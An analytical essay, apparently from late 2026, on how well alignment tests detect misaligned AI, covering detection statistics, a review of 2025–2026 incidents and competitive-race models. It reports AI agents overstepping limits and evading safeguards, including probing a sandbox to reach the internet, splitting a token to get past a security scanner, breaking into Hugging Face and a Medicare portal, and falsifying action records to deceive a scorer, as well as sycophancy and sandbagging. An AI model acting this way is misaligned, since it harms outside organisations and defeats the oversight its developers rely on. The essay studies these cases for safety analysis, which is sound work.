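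The hidden quarter is an assumption, and there is little evidence on the true figure. *AuditBench* shows that hiding is possible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess, and the models confessed much less often while still showing the planted behaviour. But the researchers produced this result deliberately, and a developer would try to avoid it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It used those failures to create new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in real use. That is better evidence of a repair than a second pass on the same test, but it covers only behaviour that someone could see, so a well-hidden fault would look the same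 as a repaired one.

One of the supporting claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is that there was little significant risk from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. A claim like this needs evidence about how the developer trained the model, because you can't tell from the final test results whether training has made the tests less reliable.

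### Several tests with the same blind spot

Developers use more than one test. How much the additional results add to the evidence depends on whether the tests miss the same misaligned systems, though many results together sound much more convincing than one.

If each test detects 30% of misaligned systems and the tests are independent, five tests together will detect 83%. If all five detect the same 30%, together they will still detect only 30%.

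A more realistic case might be somewhere in between. Suppose half of the misaligned systems recognise every test and behave well during it, and each test has an independent 60% chance of catching each system in the other half. One test would detect 30% of the misaligned systems, and five would detect 49%.

With m at 50% and the overall false-alarm rate held at 10%, passing one such test leaves a 44% chance of misalignment. Passing five leaves 36%, as does passing a thousand. If the five tests were independent, passing them all would leave 16%, so a developer who wrongly treats them as independent will estimate the risk at less than half its actual level.

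Real tests seem to share weaknesses. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the investigator did badly with every tool, even though some work very differently. Li and colleagues found that three of the latest models usually recognised a range of benchmarks as tests. If a model hides something when it recognises a test, it could do so in all of these benchmarks.

A test that works differently can be worth more than many more tests of the same kind. In the sandbagging game, training the models helped find a sandbagger that 160 person-hours of other work had missed. The same reasoning supports using records of real work alongside artificial scenarios, and examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Still, using different methods doesn't guarantee independent results, because an AI investigator might misunderstand the evidence from each of them in the same way.

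### From evidence to a rating

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to decide whether to put a system into use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. As well as reporting good test results, the developer has to explain why they should be believed, which is why Li and colleagues want developers to report how easily models recognise each test.

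OpenAI has at least made progress depend on such evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, was on hold while it did smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment". That phrase doesn't specify how low the probability of misalignment must be for the evidence to be good enough.

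In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. The rating is for the chance of significant harm made possible by its models' misaligned actions, not the chance that Opus 5 is misaligned or that the tests missed something. A misaligned model could still get a low rating if it were watched too closely to do much damage.

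Anthropic's argument rested largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and didn't seem worse aligned. Tests of its ability to act covertly gave no reason to be less confident than before. Monitoring of its internal use had found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception. This is a reasonable way to assess a small change, but any mistake in the earlier rating carries over to the new one.

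Anthropic has acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" (research post quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating from "very low" to "low". In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic explained that incidents it had disclosed had made it more uncertain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later.

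An incident can be evidence about the tests as well as about the model involved. If it lowers someone's estimate of d from 80% to 60%, then with m at 50% and f at 10%, the chance of misalignment after a pass rises from 18% to 31%. The increase applies to every model that passed the same tests, including those with no incidents.

Anthropic describes alignment risk as "very low" in its account for Opus 5 and "low" in its summary for Opus 5.5, without attaching a percentage to either term. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the later Mythos 5.2, but called Anthropic's judgements about small changes in risk "a function of vibes".

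The fullest version of the argument is in Anthropic's August Risk Report. One of its main claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It says that each of these shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

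Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a very strong one only if they don't all depend on the same thing. If the tests have a blind spot, they could have missed the same problem in both the earlier and the current models. Anthropic's good experience with the earlier models would then add little to its good assessment of the current ones. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

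The overall risk estimate depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment existed. The size of the remaining risk depends on what probabilities these phrases stand for. A 10% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm would leave a risk of up to 4%. With chances of 1% and 80%, the risk would be at most 0.2%. Both pairs fit the ordinary meaning of the phrases, but the first risk is twenty times the second.

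## What was caught before release and what was not, 2025–2026

Another way to judge the tests is to look at when developers found faults that nobody had planted. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 are public in enough detail to be useful. They range from a chatbot that flattered its users to a group of AI agents that broke into another company's servers. A developer reportedly found the problem in its own tests and held the model back in only one case.

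### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and launched the update.

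By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI thinks a training signal it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made the model more agreeable. The trial also measured whether users liked the model, so an overly agreeable model would score well. Only the expert testers used a different standard, and OpenAI now says it should have paid them more attention.

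The model wasn't seeking power or hiding anything, so this case provides little evidence about deceptive systems. It does show that several tests can miss a fault that then becomes obvious within three days of ordinary use. The case falls somewhere between deploying a fault undetected and deploying it knowingly, because the testers had noticed that something was wrong but hadn't worked out what.

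### Failures found in limited use

In July 2026, OpenAI described some of the failures it had seen in limited internal use of its model built for long tasks.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest rules called for public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then posted its entry. Earlier models had stopped at this point. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

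In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI then replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

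This still counts as deployment, but OpenAI had kept it small enough for the mistake to be cheap.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could download software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

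The agents discovered they could leave notes for one another on the package server. They also found flaws that let them make the server fetch things from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used passwords and other credentials they had found online to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

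The technical report from OpenAI lists several earlier signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
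- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package server, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They repaired the server, which also wiped the message board, and restarted the hacking evaluations on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the incident with its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert led its staff to credentials stolen from Hugging Face. That was nine days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

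The monitoring had worked up to a point. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A better test won't help much if a developer already has all the evidence it needs but that evidence is spread across teams that don't talk to each other.

The break-in is an example of the unintentional route, since the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. But some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

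OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have made a difference. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. This should be more reassuring about commercial use than about internal use, where those safeguards are often absent.

### What the agents were after

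Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The trouble started with tasks that were probably unsolvable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the hacking. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail any that had cheated.

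The agents therefore set out to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. But OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data were interested in tampering with records of their own actions. About 7% managed to make the record show a different command from the one they ran, though METR saw this only in small trials. When the agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they mentioned deceiving the automated scorer but never people.

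All this looks more like extreme cheating on an exam than a bid for power, but one finding fits that description less well. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. For example, they set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers and shut down. An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to do this. OpenAI also saw agents gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group, without reasoning about whether these would help with their own tasks.

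METR acknowledges that it had to take a lot on trust. Because the transcripts were so long, most of the reading was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch these agents lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the short visit and the narrow range of dates that the investigators could examine.

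### Breaches that came to light later

The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to review its old records. It found that on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending had tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government agency. The agent then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

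OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, an OpenAI executive agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

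Another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes agents using wiki sites as message boards. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters had broken the story. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

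Anthropic's models also breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the company disclosed in late July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency. Some of the breaches dated back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A model in a misconfigured evaluation may attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise, so these breaches are weaker evidence of bad aims than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents recognised that they had departed from their task. They are still good evidence that a test can do damage outside the laboratory.

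### A release withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported in late September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The tests worked as intended. They found a problem before customers had the model, and OpenAI acted on the result. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly exceeded their authorised scope over the preceding summer, so the testers knew what to look for. They might not have looked as hard for an unfamiliar fault. The report does not establish how often the model overstepped or how much OpenAI staff had already used it.

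### The cases by time of discovery

The table sorts the cases by how the problem was discovered. GPT-6.1 Astra is in the top row on the generous assumption that nobody relied on it before the tests.

| When or how the problem was found | Case | Who brought it to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any use | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's testers | Before the planned release |
| During internal use or testing with real-world reach | Long-horizon model | OpenAI staff watching a limited deployment | Not published |
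| During internal use or testing with real-world reach | Medicare portal | OpenAI, searching old records | Up to 54 days |
| During internal use or testing with real-world reach | Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Up to about four months before disclosure |
| After release | GPT-4o update | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | Three days |
| By outsiders | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days for OpenAI to make the link |
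| By outsiders | German wiki | Reuters, though OpenAI staff reportedly knew | Weeks |

The outsiders' row overlaps with the others because the attack on Hugging Face also took place during testing. The times aren't strictly comparable, since GPT-4o's is measured from when the update began to reach users, and those for Anthropic's models end only when the public found out.

These seven cases are not a fair sample of misaligned systems, so catching one of the seven does not mean that tests catch 14% of such systems.

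### Missing cases

The most obvious gap in the record is incidents that nobody has noticed, and the Medicare breach was nearly one of them. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents and was still using AI models to search around 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search covers testing back to November 2025. Earlier incidents could therefore remain unknown, and the many cases reported in the summer of 2026 may partly reflect when people started looking.

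The public record also omits some faults that testing caught. A developer that finds and fixes a fault in testing has little reason to announce it, and the public learned from the press why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A break-in at another company is much harder to keep quiet. The record could therefore make tests look less effective than they are, even though undiscovered incidents make them look more effective.

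Two independent searches could help estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered. Suppose live monitoring finds 30 incidents and a separate review of old records finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The review found two-thirds of the monitor's incidents. If it also found two-thirds of all incidents, there are about 60 in total. The two searches found 50 of them, so about 10 are still undiscovered. If only 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 240, with 175 undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way. The method underestimates the total if both searches miss the same kinds of incident, which is likely when AI models with similar weaknesses do the searching.

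People outside the companies also don't know how many deployments there have been. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If those runs included 100 incidents, the rate per run would be at most one in ten million. But if OpenAI had trained ten models and all the incidents came from five of them, half of its models would have been involved. The share of models involved is closer to what we need for m, the chance that a system is misaligned, and nobody has published it.

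Other companies' records are just as incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log them systematically. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one country's government sites and depends on how well the search works.

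Most known cases involve agents taking unauthorised actions to finish a task. The Medicare agent was looking for statistics, and the long-horizon model was trying to submit its contest entry. There is no good evidence that any of these systems had a lasting aim to gain power, or was behaving well in tests while waiting for a chance to act.

However, Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking doesn't require a lasting aim, and agents that take over a server to get a better score arguably meet it. These agents are far from causing $1 trillion of damage, and it is debatable whether they have enough strategic awareness to count as APS systems.

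### Two readings of the same record

To an optimist, the incidents look like the clumsy early failures that Garfinkel expected. The agents wrote down what they were doing, argued with one another and did limited damage. People noticed before anything worse happened, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Detection also seems to be getting faster. After OpenAI began monitoring its training runs in real time, it alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, compared with almost 12 weeks for the Medicare breach.

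A pessimist can reply that these agents weren't hiding from people. They filled a company server with messages until it crashed, and OpenAI still took weeks to understand what was happening. A system that was trying to avoid human attention would presumably have gone undetected for longer. The agents also practised falsifying records. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, sometimes because training rewarded it.

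Pessimists seem right about detection. In most of these cases, the developer learned of the problem only after the system had affected the outside world, and some of the earlier evidence had gone unread or been misunderstood. Optimists have the better case on motives, because investigators could read the agents' written reasoning and found a fixation on scores rather than a plan to escape human control. That finding is less reassuring if later systems stop writing down this kind of reasoning.

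Fewer reported incidents in 2027 wouldn't settle the argument, since the systems might be hiding better. Knowing who found the incidents would be more informative. If developers' monitoring has improved, outsiders such as Hugging Face should rarely be the first to notice them. If developers' own counts fall while outsiders keep finding breaches, the systems have probably become harder to catch.

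## Competitive pressure and deployment after a warning

Finding misalignment prevents harm only if the developer then repairs the system or holds it back. Some people expect that a developer will know its system is misaligned, or have good reason to suspect it, and deploy it anyway because a rival is close behind. Carlsmith's story of the clever chimpanzees is an example. Someone who holds this view can be very optimistic about testing and still expect a catastrophe.

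### How competition acts on the formula

In the formula from the first section, the chance of deploying a misaligned system is m × [(1 − d) × a + d × k]. Competition can make each of these terms worse.

Competitive pressure lowers the detection rate (d) mainly by leaving less time for tests. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A shorter review can still be good if automated tests replace slow manual ones. But the blue team in the sandbagging audit found one of the sandbaggers only in a second round, which a company in a hurry might not have allowed.

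The variable a is below 1 if the developer sometimes holds back a system that has passed, for instance because its staff have a vague sense that something is wrong. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had that sense about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the company launched it. People who want to launch find such doubts easy to dismiss, which pushes a towards 1. If they also persuade themselves to record a worrying result as a pass, they lower d.

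The chance of deployment after a warning (k) rises when managers fear that a rival will overtake them. Holding back is less attractive if the rival will take the developer's customers, and it seems to achieve less if the rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous. Competition can also raise the chance that the system is misaligned in the first place (m), because it leaves developers less time for alignment work.

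Suppose m is 50%, d is 80%, k is 10%, and the developer deploys everything that passes, so a is 1. The chance of deploying a misaligned system is then 14%. If competition raises k to 30%, the chance is 22%. If it also cuts d to 70%, the chance is 25.5%.

### What better detection can achieve

The table keeps m at 50% and a at 1, and gives the chance of deploying a misaligned system.

| Detection rate (d) | k = 10% | k = 50% |
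|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 30% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 25% |

Raising d from 80% to 90% removes about a third of the risk when k is 10%, but only a twelfth when k is 50%. With k at 50%, even perfect tests would leave the risk at 25%. A developer in that position would do better to keep its existing tests and act on their warnings more often, since lowering k to 10% would reduce the risk from 30% to 14%.

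In general, each extra percentage point of d lowers the risk by m × (a − k) points. If k equals a, the developer is as likely to deploy a system that fails as one that passes, so testing makes no difference to what it deploys.

The quality of the tests can also affect k. Suppose 5% of systems are misaligned, and the tests catch 80% of those but also flag 10% of aligned systems. Out of 100 systems, they would flag an average of 4 misaligned ones and 9.5 aligned ones, so about seven in ten warnings would be false. A manager who has seen several false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one, and a competitor's launch date gives her a self-interested reason to doubt it too. Fewer false alarms could therefore make developers more willing to act on a warning, even if the tests caught no more misaligned systems.

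### Externalities and the number of developers

Carlsmith's comparison with carbon emissions suggests that a developer can gain from taking a risk whose harm would fall mostly on other people. He adds that a single deployment may raise the overall risk only slightly, so each developer can regard its own contribution as negligible even though the contributions add up. Fear for their own lives may not stop decision-makers either, since people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, military victory and scientific discovery.

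Competitive pressure can then reinforce itself. A developer that would have taken more time over safety if its position were secure takes less. Its rivals accept more risk to keep up, which puts more pressure on the first developer, and eventually each has to tolerate more risk or drop out. Carlsmith also worries that developers who spend least on safety will scale up fastest, so the least careful developers will have the most powerful systems. He thinks the correlation between social responsibility and access to talent and resources partly offsets this.

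Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of deploying a misaligned system. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. If their failures fully coincide, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed method, that chance is 5%, but all ten fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases. Whether the second case is better depends on how much easier it is to contain one misaligned system than ten.

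Carlsmith also suggests an analogy with the "winner's curse". The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, and the first developer to deploy may similarly be the one who most underestimated the danger. Suppose five developers assess similar systems that each have a 20% chance of being misaligned. Their estimates are 8%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 32%, which average 20%. If each would deploy at any estimate below 10%, only the developer with the 8% estimate deploys.

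His counterexample is the drug industry, where rivalry hasn't destroyed safety. A company generally can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so skipping the trials doesn't let the company sell it sooner. This is good evidence that rivalry doesn't have to produce a high k. It is less useful for forecasting AI, because the head of a leading AI company was still asking the US Congress for mandatory testing in November 2026. Also, if a rule only blocked sales, companies could still deploy AI internally.

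### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

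A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

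Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change given what the others are doing. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

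s × e / µ = 1/n, or s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose total safety. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. No team wants a disaster, but each chooses this level as a sensible response to what the others choose.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

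| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in all these examples, but it can make one less likely when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and if skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

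More surprisingly, the teams are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a team that leads by 1 or more takes every precaution. A close rival therefore makes the leader less careful, but only if the leader knows the rival is close. Still, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

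The model leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers, which provide most of the protection people have from dangerous drugs. Only one team can win, and the winner always deploys. Each team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. Precautions always slow a team down, although Carlsmith points out that some alignment work makes a system more useful. Nobody tests the finished system, so we can't use the model to predict how a developer would respond to a warning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several refinements, including levels of enmity that vary between teams, uncertainty about safety levels, and a race that unfolds over time.

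A legal minimum of 0.9 for s would greatly reduce the risk in the example with five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 and no information. Every team would still prefer to be slightly less careful than its rivals, so they would all settle at exactly 0.9. The chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 10%. Each team would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.18, even though no team would follow the rule alone. But this result assumes that a regulator can measure how safe a system is, and the audit experiments suggest that this is difficult.

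### Policies that depend on rivals

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

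These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on its least careful rival. The reasoning behind the clause also fits misuse better than misalignment. A criminal who can already get help with a weapon from one company's model gains little from a second model. But a rival's misaligned system does not make OpenAI's own system safer, and a second misaligned system adds another chance of disaster. If OpenAI applied its first condition strictly, it could rarely use the clause for misalignment. The clause allows OpenAI to yield to competition under certain conditions, but does not show that it has done so.

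Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped a commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation.

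Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, when the pressure to deploy would be strongest. The leading team in the race model behaves similarly when it can see its rivals. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments about competitors in the July 2026 version of the policy.

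The argument against pausing alone has some merit. In the example of ten independent developers, if one withdrew permanently, the chance of at least one failure would fall only from 40% to 37%. That benefit would disappear if its absence made the other nine slightly less careful, raising each one's chance of failure from 5% to 5.5%. But every developer could use this argument to justify not pausing. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

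This is the clearest case of yielding to competition, because Anthropic cited competition as a reason for withdrawing a promise. We should therefore expect a higher k in a close race, though changing a policy is quite different from deploying a system known to be misaligned.

### Pauses after incidents

The companies' behaviour in the summer of 2026 was more encouraging than their policies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

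In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), written in mid-August, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler compared the AI companies' situation to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. An AI developer that slows down therefore has no assurance that its competitors won't overtake it.

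In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. These decisions are the best evidence of restraint under competition. OpenAI had a clear warning, but it also had a valuable model and a competitor, Anthropic, that released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026).

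However, OpenAI may have given up less than usual by delaying a training run, because it couldn't serve all its customers at the time. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power in September because of demand for its Astra model, and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

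Public pressure probably helped too. A company whose agents have broken into another company has to consider lawsuits, regulators and its reputation as well as its rivals. Whether OpenAI paused out of conscience or embarrassment doesn't affect the estimate of k, but it matters for predicting what a company will do about a warning that stays private. In late June, when only OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board, they let the run continue. They may not have understood what they were seeing, so they did not clearly decide to ignore a known danger. Their response is still a reason not to assume that OpenAI would show the same restraint after every warning as it did in September.

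GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the July attack, is harder to classify because OpenAI sells it with stronger safeguards than those agents had. Whether this counts as deployment after a warning depends on whether one thinks the safeguards adequately fix the problem or merely hide it.

We can't estimate k from the public record, because companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose going ahead despite a warning. The most informative case would be a profitable model that failed a private test just before a rival's launch, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

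### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for part of the lost time.

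This is a sign of restraint, but it is weak evidence about k, because the company wasn't responding to a finished model failing a test. It might instead lower m or raise d by giving staff more time for alignment and testing.

The size of the sacrifice is also hard to judge. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks, it would do as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to do in 92. It would still lose six weeks relative to any rival that had sped up equally.

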